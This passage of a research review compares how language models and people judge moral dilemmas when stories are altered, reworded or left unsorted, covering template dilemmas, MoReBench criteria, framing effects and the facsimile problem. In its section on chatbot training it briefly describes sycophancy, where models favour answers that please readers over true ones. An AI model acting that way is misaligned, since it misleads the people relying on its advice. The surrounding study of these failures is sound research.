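The overall scores were also low. GPT-4, the best model, put 41.9% of the stories in the same category as people did (yes, no or ambiguous). Calling every story ambiguous would have matched people on 46.8%. GPT-4 did better at telling the clear cases apart. Given a random "yes" story and a random "no" story, it would rank the "yes" story higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

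### Building one dilemma from a template

Matched versions of the same story make a better test. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues wrote a template and had GPT-4 fill in the blanks.

One of the stories is about Noor, an architect who has the opportunity to renovate a city park. GPT-4 first supplied a good result, which is better facilities, and a harm, which is that residents temporarily lose a park they love. Three choices then determine the rest of the story:

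| Choice | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| How is the harm related to the good? | Means: to improve the facilities, the renovation requires depriving residents of the park | Side effect: the renovation improves the facilities and also deprives residents of the park |
| Is the harm avoidable? | Avoidable: without Noor's renovation, residents would keep the park | Inevitable: they would lose it anyway, because the city has ordered construction |
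| Does Noor act? | Action: Noor renovates the park | Omission: a colleague renovates it, and Noor doesn't prevent this |

(The wording of the side-effect version is an illustration.) If we choose means, inevitable and action, Noor renovates the park, which requires closing it to residents, but the city's order would have closed it anyway. If we change only "inevitable" to "avoidable", residents lose the park because of Noor. The three choices give eight versions of each story, and GPT-4 produced 50 stories, or 400 versions.

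The researchers had 80 people rate the harms and benefits separately, to check that they were suitably matched. They used the mild ones in the main experiment, because severe harm can hide the effects of other factors. Then 100 people rated whether the action was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. The ratings covered all eight versions of ten of the stories, with about 20 ratings per version. The next table shows how the ratings changed.

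| Comparison | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Action instead of omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged the same versions. Like people, both found the action less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means or was avoidable. These were the two factors that had the expected effects in people. Neither model clearly distinguished acting from letting a colleague act. The models' permissibility ratings also tended to rise and fall with people's from story to story. Their intention ratings matched people's less well, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

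Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of action in people either, but their interval for permissibility runs from 0.02 to 0.15. If anything, people found acting slightly more permissible, the opposite of omission bias. One reason may be that the omission is a failure to stop a colleague, which people may judge differently from failing to stop a runaway trolley.

The Noor story has another problem. Losing the park seems to be a side effect even in the version that calls it a means, because the park's facilities would improve just as much if the builders could keep it open during the work. In the flooded seed vault from the first section, by contrast, the harm is a means, because the water would get through if the technician's body weren't wedged in the gate. The problem with the Noor story may help explain why the effect on people was so small, and the models may have reacted to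 the phrase "as a means to" and not to how the harm and the good were connected. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 had trouble keeping means and side effects apart when it wrote the stories.

The stories were previously unpublished, but GPT-4 wrote them, so their style and assumptions were presumably familiar to it. A park renovation is also a fairly ordinary situation. The result shows that the models could apply a familiar distinction to new but ordinary stories, which are only a mild test of how they handle unfamiliar cases.

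### Adding a compromise and a new approach

All of these experiments limit the available choices, but in real life people often look for other options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest put an AI system in a difficult position.

One added option is a compromise that keeps something important from each side. The other reframes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, a new person or a different timescale. In the dilemma where your roommate is in trouble during your important call, a compromise might be to check on your roommate for ten minutes and then rejoin the call if it is safe to leave. A reframed option might be to ask your roommate's sister to come over.

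Thirty-one people, all under 35, took part in the choice experiments, and five judged each dilemma. Fifteen models judged the same dilemmas. Compromises were the most popular choice among people and most of the models. People preferred one of the two added options in 61% of the dilemmas, and the models did so in 60% on average.

Despite this near-perfect overall match, there is a large difference when the results are split by who wrote the added options. People wrote them for 164 of the dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and models chose an added option from each source.

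| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose options written by GPT-5 twice as often as those written by people, while human participants chose both at almost the same rate. The models therefore matched people's average across the whole dataset but not their choices in either half.

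The gap was nearly as large for the other models, so GPT-5 was not simply favouring its own work. The models may all favour a certain style of writing, or GPT-5's options may have been better. In a separate comparison, 61 people usually preferred alternatives written by GPT-5 to those written by people, which supports the second explanation. But if GPT-5's options were better, it is odd that the people choosing among four options showed no such preference. Choi and colleagues note that the two sources covered different dilemmas, which may also explain part of the gap.

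### Why agreement looked higher on the added options

Choi and colleagues report that models agreed with people more often when people chose an added option. In those dilemmas, models also chose an added option 67% of the time on average. When people chose an original option, models chose an original option 50% of the time.

Most of this difference would arise even if the models ignored the dilemmas. On average, the models chose an added option about 60% of the time. If they had done so whatever people chose, they would have agreed with people about 60% of the time when people chose an added option and about 40% of the time when people chose an original one. The actual figures are seven points higher for the added options and ten points higher for the original ones. The models followed people's choices a little, but they showed no special agreement about when a dilemma calls for a compromise.

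The instructions also affected the models' choices. Choi and colleagues told the models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favours a compromise almost by definition. When they gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt, all 12 chose the added options less often, and their average fell from 58% to 49%. If the main experiment had used that prompt, the models would have looked less inclined than people to choose an added option.

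Adding options also changed which values the choices expressed, according to labels assigned by another model. In the dilemmas from films, both people and models more often made choices that expressed wisdom, meaning careful judgment about consequences. But the share of choices expressing freedom fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in the seven models with published figures, and by less than one point among people.

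## Finding the moral problem in an unsorted story

Someone who writes a dilemma for an experiment has usually picked out the moral problem already, by keeping the facts that matter, leaving out most of the others, and asking which of two options is right. In ordinary life, people have to notice a moral problem before they can think about it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) therefore calls for researchers to test models on unfiltered information and to assess the quality of their reasoning as well as their verdicts. Two studies of what models notice have reached nearly opposite conclusions, although the philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote both.

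### Two experiments with twelve stories each

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five tasks: spotting the morally relevant features of a story, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and identifying what else one needs to know. They gave all five tasks to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were current when the study first appeared in 2025.

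The first experiment used 12 published stories. In one, a company sends a reviewer named Emma a product that she finds poor and potentially harmful, and she has to decide whether to criticize it publicly or keep quiet. The story states the possible harm and both options.

The stories in the second experiment came from an unpublished database. GPT-4o rewrote 30 of them to remove morally loaded words, and a moral philosopher picked the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see if it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train passes, and boxes cover the floors. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice that the children may need help. The moral problem is easier to find in other stories. In one, a dying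 grandmother asks her grandson to have her life support switched off, and details such as the white walls and cold air do little to hide the problem.

For each experiment, 22 people recruited online answered three stories each, and the researchers chose the best answer to each story. In the second experiment, they also chose the best answers from 12 professional philosophers. They used the first answer each model gave, so only the human participants benefited from this selection.

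Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of the five tasks. To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))),

where β is the strength of each source of answers. They set β to 0 for the lay people, so a model with β = 0.33 would beat the lay answer about 58% of the time. The table converts the published scores for spotting relevant features into these percentages.

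| Model | Beats lay people, published stories | Beats lay people, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

### Did the order reverse?

Only Claude and DeepSeek went from significantly better than people to significantly worse, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a "striking reversal". GPT-4o and o1 lost their lead, Gemini fell behind, and Llama remained level with people.

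Results on the other tasks changed less. Three models weighed the features better than people did in the published stories, while Claude and Gemini did worse than people in the new ones. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions about the new stories, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

Because the lay answers are the zero point, a better set of lay answers in the second experiment would lower every model's score. Each set contained only 12 answers, so this could easily happen by chance. But it can't explain why Claude also fell from fourth to last among the six models. DeepSeek's small deficit is weaker evidence. The second experiment made 35 comparisons with lay people, and one or two would probably reach significance even if there were no real differences.

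The experiments also can't show whether the irrelevant details caused the drop, because the second set of stories was new, had less loaded wording and covered different situations. To isolate the effect of the details, the researchers would have had to test the same stories with and without them.

The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in a story, or perhaps the raters didn't reward the kind of answer philosophers give. On average, 72% to 73% of raters agreed on the winner of a comparison. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because with about nine to twelve raters per comparison, the larger side would average a little over 60% if everyone chose at random. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters, as style did in the studies of moral advice.

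### A thousand stories with distractions

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, supports a more optimistic view. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 stories, then added distractions such as irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories, and the emotional stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features with and without the distractions.

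The researchers compared the lists using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a row of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the closest possible match scores 1. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between a model's two lists stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated stories averaged about 0.61. A very small model, tested as a check, scored close to 0.61 under several of the distractions.

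An average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine have a match in the second list that scores 0.86. If the tenth and most important feature is missing from that list, and its closest match scores only 0.61, the average falls by less than 0.03. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the same generic list would score even higher.

The follow-up also tests a different ability from the one Ethan's story requires. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 for "a clear moral tension" and favoured the stories whose vocabulary most clearly signalled a moral theme. The models therefore had to ignore distractions around an obvious problem, whereas in Ethan's story they have to recognize a problem that isn't obvious from the wording. The follow-up also had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are now better than people at this.

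In his overview of this research, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls the original set of 12 stories "just too small" and concludes from the follow-up that models "see right through the noise". He is right about the size, but the larger study doesn't replace the smaller one, because it doesn't compare models with people and it makes the moral problem much easier to notice.

### MoReBench and its scoring lists

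The other study reuses *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI system has to act. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a list of at least 20 criteria for a good answer, and a second expert reviewed the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total.

Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. It also belongs to one of five categories: identifying what matters, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against one another, being helpful and avoiding harm. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by including the point and a negative one by avoiding it. Ignoring the minus signs, the score is

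100 × (total weight of satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria).

In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The student's psychologist has refused to write a letter calling the dog an emotional support animal, so the student is thinking of buying a letter online. Suppose the list had only three criteria: considering the dog's welfare (+2), considering the student's distress (+3), and recommending a dishonest letter (−3). An answer that considers the dog's welfare and advises against the letter but overlooks the student's distress would score 100 × (2 + 3) / 8 = 62.5.

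The original study used another model, GPT-oss-120b, to grade the reasoning that models write before they answer. On average, the reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harm, but only 53% of those for identifying what matters and 48% of those for weighing considerations.

### Asking the models for a list

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores come mostly from the way the models were tested. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer should contain, but the models were only asked to discuss the dilemma. A sensible discussion may leave out a point its author knows, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. Seven models wrote their own scoring lists for 100 dilemmas, and GPT-oss-120b judged whether each human criterion had an equivalent in the model's list.

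| Model | Human content in the model's list | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Negative criteria count differently in the two columns. An open answer gets credit for avoiding a bad recommendation, while a list gets credit only for mentioning it as something to penalize. This difference probably doesn't inflate the lists' scores, since avoiding a bad recommendation is usually easier than thinking to list it.

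Zhu and Lazar also blame the human lists. The instructions required each criterion to cover a single point that most good answers would include, but many criteria are narrower. For the German shepherd, the human criterion requires an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's own criterion mostly requires considering whether campus life suits the dog. The same answer failed the human criterion and passed the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the human criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%.

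Next, GPT-5.4 checked all the public human criteria and proposed more general versions of those it found too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

### Why almost every model did well

Small models did surprisingly well at writing lists. Mistral 7B's lists covered more of the human content than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On average, the three large models led the four small ones by only about three points on lists, versus 15 on open answers. The small models came out before MoReBench, so they can't have memorized its criteria. Either most of the philosophers' points are common knowledge, or the comparison is too lenient.

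The prompt gives some reason to suspect the second. It specified at least 20 criteria and named the five categories, so even a model that barely understood the dilemma could write generic criteria about affected people, long-term consequences and honesty. One could measure how much credit such criteria get by comparing each human list with a model's list for a different dilemma, but Zhu and Lazar don't report doing this.

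The results also depend on how lenient the judge is. GPT-oss-120b had to decide only whether two criteria made the same underlying point. In the original study, it agreed reasonably well with human experts on whether answers met the criteria, but matching one criterion to another is a different task. When Zhu and Lazar used embeddings to compare the lists for all 500 public dilemmas, 46.5% of the human points had no close match in the models' lists. That measure is probably too strict, because about a third of the pairs that GPT-5.4 accepted as equivalent in the other analysis fell below the threshold for a close match. The two methods still leave a wide range of plausible estimates for how many human points the models miss.

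Models also missed some points that people listed. In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write a celebratory article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The human list notes that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's list lacked both points but included consulting an editor and recognizing that the facts were incomplete. In the 100 dilemmas where human lists seemed to contain the most unmatched points, about 36% of the points found only in the human lists concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 15% of those found only in the models' lists. The models' extra points were more often about good reasoning in general, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion. The models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points, but that count is weak evidence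 of how well they understood the particular case.

The rewritten criteria raise a similar problem. One original criterion requires an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the therapist with no clear way forward. The new version requires only that it mention the practical implications of refusing medication, which nearly any relevant answer would do. Among five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, scores on these criteria rose from 52–59 before the rewrite to 94–97 after it, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored within a point of GPT-5.4. Removing an arbitrary requirement makes a test fairer, but a test that almost every answer passes cannot distinguish careful reasoning from adequate reasoning.

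Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. A model can put both the dog's welfare and the student's distress on a list without deciding what to do if they conflict. Zhu and Lazar recognize this difference, and add that the lists can't be used to test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. The list experiment therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that models can weigh considerations and give a reasonable analysis.

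Their objection to treating 70 as a poor score is stronger. The original study contains a small human baseline for the open answers, although Lazar complains that there is none. To check the scoring, experts wrote good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Two groups of these answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The study describes a scale that starts at 0, but its printed formula starts at −1, so the experts' average is either about 54 or about 77 on the 100-point scale. The large models scored between these two figures, at 68 to 72. Even a good human answer evidently leaves out many of the listed points.

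### Knowing a consideration and picking it out

A model may identify the dog's welfare as relevant when asked to list criteria, yet not bring it up when the student asks only about the letter. The small models scored about 84% on lists and 55 on open answers. Part of that gap comes from what the two tasks request, but people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom ask for 20 criteria first.

Zhu and Lazar's main result is therefore evidence about moral knowledge in general. It suggests that when models fail on a plainly stated dilemma, the cause is probably not ignorance of the relevant considerations. The second experiment by Kilov and colleagues bears more directly on new cases, because the stories were unpublished and the models had to work out what mattered in them. But its evidence is much weaker, because it used only 12 stories and the models are now well out of date. A better test would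 give people and current models the same new story in two versions, one that calls the children neglected and one that only describes their clothes.

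## What the experiments share and where they differ

Dillion and colleagues found that models rank acts in unaltered stories much as people do, but Grizzard found that models often disagree with people about how good or bad each act is. The table compares 15 experiments in which researchers altered a story or a question, created new stories, or left the moral problem unstated. The years show roughly when the models came out.

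| Study | What changed | Models | Did people face the same change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | A word or a letter, and with it the meaning | 4, 2023–25 | Yes | Ratings move 2.20 points in people, 0.42–1.25 in models |
| Thomas and colleagues | Small edits, half of which change the right answer | 4, 2025 | No | Accuracy usually 2–5 points lower on edited stories |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Loaded wording for much the same act | GPT-3, up to 2022 | Yes | GPT-3 excuses a robbery described as help, most people don't |
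| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Narrator, tone or details of a Reddit post | 4, 2024–25 | No | Point of view flips 24.3% of verdicts, surface edits 7.5% |
| Shaw and colleagues | An unrelated story placed first | 4, 2024–25 | No | GPT-4.1 calls everyday acts wrong 86.5% of the time after an unpleasant story, 55.0% without one |
| Cheung and colleagues | "Yes" and "no" exchanged, acting and not acting exchanged | 4, 2023–24 | Yes | In everyday conflicts, "yes" and "no" wordings differ by 4.6 points in people, 9.8–33.7 in models |
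| Lee and colleagues | Acting and not acting exchanged | 13, 2024–26 | No | Ten models prefer inaction |
| Oh and Demberg | Labels, order and punctuation | Several, 2023–24 | No | In three models, 9–78% of answers change |
| Huang | Verb, order and labels of the answers | 10, 2025–26 | Only in part | Strong pulls on some yes-or-no answers, fairly stable ratings |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Consequences, suffering or a relative stressed | 22, 2023–25 | Yes | Models move 5–10 points on average, people 8–12 |
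| Jin and colleagues | Reasons for breaking a rule | InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes | 64.4% right, against 60.8% for always answering "no" |
| Nie and colleagues | Means, personal force and other factors in published stories | Several, 2022–23 | Yes | No clear preference for harm as a side effect |
| Fränken and colleagues | Means, avoidability and action in new stories | 2, 2023 | Yes | The same two factors matter to models and people |
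| Choi and colleagues | Two options added | 15, including GPT-5 (2025) | Yes | Models choose an added option 60% of the time, people 61% |
| Kilov and colleagues | Moral problem left unstated | 6, 2024–25 | Yes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats people 53% of the time on published stories, 41% on new ones |

### Two opposite mistakes

Models are sometimes too rigid and sometimes erratic. GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on the shaved elder even though the facts had changed. With the facts unchanged, Llama 3 8B often switched its verdict when two vertical bars appeared in the prompt.

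The same models can hold to a preference despite bad consequences and still change their answers when a dilemma is reworded. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, describes a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and kept to their preferences even when the text specified bad consequences. Yet the strongest models' answers to different formulations of the same dilemma agreed only 60% to 80% of the time. Someone who puts truth first on principle may well disregard the consequences, but has no reason to change sides when the question is worded differently.

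The evidence that models keep their verdicts too often is better than the evidence that they change them too often. Schröder, Jin and their colleagues could show the first mistake because they had human judgments of the same cases. Of the studies in which models changed their verdicts too often, only those by Albrecht, Cheung and their colleagues compared models with people. The lack of a human comparison matters a great deal when the narrator changes, but little for vertical bars, which no sensible person would consider morally relevant.

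### Similar texts and similar answers

Schröder and colleagues think that models give similar answers to texts that look alike. This would also explain results beyond their own 30 pairs. "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" are nearly the same text, so a model that responds to the wording will tend to answer "no" to both and contradict itself. Retelling a post in the third person rewrites most of its sentences, and it flipped more than three times as many verdicts as the surface edits did.

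Other results don't fit. Two vertical bars barely change a prompt, and a few loaded words reversed GPT-3's verdicts. The base, chatbot and Centaur versions of Llama all learned from the same pretraining text, but only the chatbot had a strong yes–no bias.

The October 2026 revision of the paper by Schröder and colleagues is more cautious than the original. The original title stated that language models "do not simulate human psychology", while the new one describes the paper as exploring their limits. In the revised abstract, Schröder and colleagues write that the rewordings made models less similar to people by an amount that "varies across models", and they advise researchers to check the similarity for their own experiment. Similarity of wording alone can't explain this variation, because all four models learned from text, yet Llama's ratings moved nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's.

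### Chatbot training

The comparison of the three Llama versions is probably the best evidence for any of the explanations. Chatbot training may also be one reason OpenAI's chatbots reacted so little to the 30 rewordings.

Oh and Demberg describe another side effect of training on human ratings, called sycophancy, in which a model favors answers that please its readers over true ones. This fits one result from the Reddit posts, where models blamed the narrator much less often in free-form replies than when choosing from a list. But models gave slightly more blame to narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong, while a sycophantic model would be expected to give them less.

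Chatbot training alone also cannot explain the differences between chatbots, such as the small Llama's much stronger preference for inaction in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. A more basic problem is that nearly every model in the table is a chatbot. Without a base model for comparison, one can attribute almost any result to the training.

### The form of the answer

Judging by Huang's results, the form of the answer explains much of the yes–no bias, most of what Oh and Demberg found, and perhaps some of the flips in the Reddit study.

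The form of a question can also make a model look rigid. In Huang's logistic curve, suppose an edit to a dilemma raises a model's stance from −0.1 to 0.1, with the gradualness *s* at 0.15. If the form has no effect, the model sides with the action 34% of the time before the edit and 66% afterwards. If the form lowers the stance by 0.4, towards "no", the figures are 3% and 12%. An experimenter who used only this form would see a change of about 8 points instead of 32 and might conclude that the edit had hardly affected the model.

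But the answer format can't explain two of the results. The test with 30 rewordings used ratings, which Huang found fairly stable, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings still barely changed. Cheung and colleagues balanced "yes" against "no" and still found a preference for inaction.

People's judgments also depend on how a question is worded. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 vignettes using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words have different meanings, so the participants weren't necessarily inconsistent. Models that changed their answers when the question was reworded in the Reddit study weren't necessarily inconsistent either.

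### Weak reasoning in older models

Some of the failures seem to be limited to older models. GPT-4 handled most of the rewordings that GPT-3 had got wrong, and the 2025 models that Thomas and colleagues tested followed most of the edits. On the exceptions to rules that InstructGPT had failed on, MINT Lab reports that GPT-4 later reached an F1 score of 84.3, about 20 points above the earlier record. That score came from combining GPT-4 with features from a psychological theory, so the newer model accounts for only part of the improvement. Lazar goes further and thinks that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

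The models' age explains the format effects less well, since Huang found strong format effects in models from 2025 and 2026. Extra reasoning made little difference to how consistently models judged Reddit posts. On one older moral test that MINT Lab describes, asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 4%, while asking them to consider counterfactuals raised it by 9% to 16%.

Better reasoning also does not necessarily bring a model's judgments closer to people's. The same summary covers a study of 52 models on self-driving car dilemmas, in which larger models tended to match human preferences better, but updates to a model sometimes moved it further away. People's verdicts depend partly on irrelevant wording, so a model that ignored such wording would match them less.

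Weak reasoning is the most plausible explanation for failures to detect what an edit changed, at least in the smaller and older models. Chatbot training and the form of the answer together explain most of the contradictory yes-or-no advice. The reversals in judgment when the narrator changes remain unexplained, because nobody knows how many of them people would also make.

One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give the 30 rewordings, along with 30 others that keep the original meaning, to the base and chatbot versions of an old model and a new one. The models and a large group of people would answer both with a rating and with a yes or no.

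### How much people change their answers

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which some would die whatever happened. Half read who an action would save and half read who it would kill, though the outcomes were identical. The wording "strongly influenced" their answers, and more people agreed to act when they read about saving.

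The best-known example concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. As McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) explain in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, people choose between a programme with a certain result and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. In the original 1981 experiment, 72% chose the certain result when it was described as 200 people being saved, but only 22% chose it when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

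Most such effects are much smaller. Across experiments that showed each wording to a different group, McDonald and colleagues found an average difference of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after they corrected for unpublished studies with weaker results. Where opinion is evenly divided, these differences amount to about 20 and 9 percentage points.

The order in which people read cases can also affect their judgments. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) includes a study in which 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged that case first, but only 78% did after judging the footbridge case. Verdicts on the footbridge case hardly changed (46% and 48%). Petrinovich and O'Neill found an order effect in one series of dilemmas and no major effect in two others. Most experiments on models avoid the problem by starting a new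 conversation for each case.

The order in which cases are presented can affect even the judgments of philosophers, who know these cases well. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, people compared taking a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Among those with doctorates in ethics, 38% judged the two equally good or bad when they read about taking it first, compared with 17% when they read about not offering it first. This 21-point gap was larger than the 11-point gap among people outside universities. In a similar dilemma about oxygen, however, the ethicists' shift was smaller and not significant.

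Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The order of the cases and the choice between "saved" and "die" in the wording affected philosophers no less than the others. Neither the delay and encouragement to reflect, nor familiarity with the problems, nor self-reported expertise in them reduced these effects. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

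Demaree-Cotton averaged 30 significant effects of order, wording and context and concluded that about 80% of people's judgments would have stayed the same under the other presentation. The remaining 20% is close to the 24.3% of verdicts that models flipped when the point of view changed, but the two figures may not be directly comparable.

The two figures measure different things, however. Suppose a new wording would turn 30 people out of 100 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes. Approval would fall by 20 points, although 40 people would answer differently. Human studies that show each person one version can detect only the net change of 20, while the model studies would count all 40 changed answers. McDonald and colleagues object to the 80% figure for a related reason. They argue that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely a given person is to change their mind. Demaree-Cotton's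 average also leaves out comparisons that found no significant effect, which makes people look less consistent than they are.

Cheung and colleagues therefore provide the most useful comparison, because they calculated the same net difference for models and people and found that the models' was at least twice as large. The other flip rates do not establish that models are less consistent than people, or that the two are about equally consistent.

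### The facsimile problem

Even a model that agreed with people after every change to a dilemma might be imitating moral judgment. Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities called this the facsimile problem in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

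The philosopher Joshua May, a member of the group, explained its proposals to UAB Reporter (2026). The group distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters in practice because a morally competent model is more likely to give good answers in untested situations.

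To detect imitation, the group recommends adversarial questions designed to make an imitator fail. The questions must be new to the model, and the expected answers must be hard to guess from similar texts. One example involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. This case presumably resembles texts about incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance might judge an act wrong even though the usual objections to incest don't apply.

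They also want researchers to vary the details of each question, making some changes that are morally relevant and some that are not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. Researchers should also repeat each scenario with different wordings and answer formats.

Testing both kinds of detail together matters because of the two opposite mistakes. A simple score would be

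*S* = *P*(verdict changes | relevant change) − *P*(verdict changes | irrelevant change).

A model that changes its verdict after 70% of the relevant changes and 20% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.5. A model that never changes its verdict scores 0, as does one that always changes it. Most of the experiments in the table test only one kind of change, so a model that rarely changes its verdict, or one that changes it after almost any edit, could do well in some of them. The score doesn't show whether the verdicts changed in the right direction, so that would need a separate check. Someone must also decide which details are relevant, and Haas and colleagues recognize that cultures differ on this.

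Other researchers have proposed tests of the reasons models give. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges the individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitator won't be able to defend them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always justified their choices in the language of the highest stages on a scale psychologists use for people's moral development. Some of the choices did not match these justifications. The paper suggests using dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer supports the wrong action, so that a model can't succeed by sounding principled.

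None of these tests can prove competence, because a good enough imitator would pass them all, including the one in which it must defend its argument. A single failure doesn't prove incompetence either. The philosophers who answered differently when the wording changed from "saved" to "die" would have failed a consistency test, but nobody concludes that they were only imitating moral judgment. A pattern of failures across many new cases would be much better evidence than one contradiction.

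May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But he also says adequate tests don't yet exist. If that's true, the evidence supports withholding judgment more than doubt.

### What 69 evaluations measured

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. The next table shows how many of those papers did each of the following.

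| Feature of the evaluation | Papers, of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Considered how the presentation of a case affects answers | 45 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested whether a model knows it needs more information | 3 |
| Gave a model raw information to search for the moral problem | 1 |

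Fewer than half of the papers checked consistency, so a model could contradict itself undetected and still do well on most of these tests. None investigated whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict, which is the main issue in the facsimile problem. About half of the experiments compared above came out after the search for papers ended, so research on altered cases has probably become more common since then.

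The counts don't measure quality. A study that reverses the order of two answers and one that retells a whole story would both count as considering presentation. Snoswell and colleagues' claim that tidy scenarios do "99% of the work" for the model is an opinion, since the survey didn't measure how much the tidying helps.

They also object to treating people's answers as the correct ones, because reasonable people disagree about hard cases. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, are supported by adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases. Consistency is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can notice that a model recommends both leaving a call and staying on it without having to know which is right.

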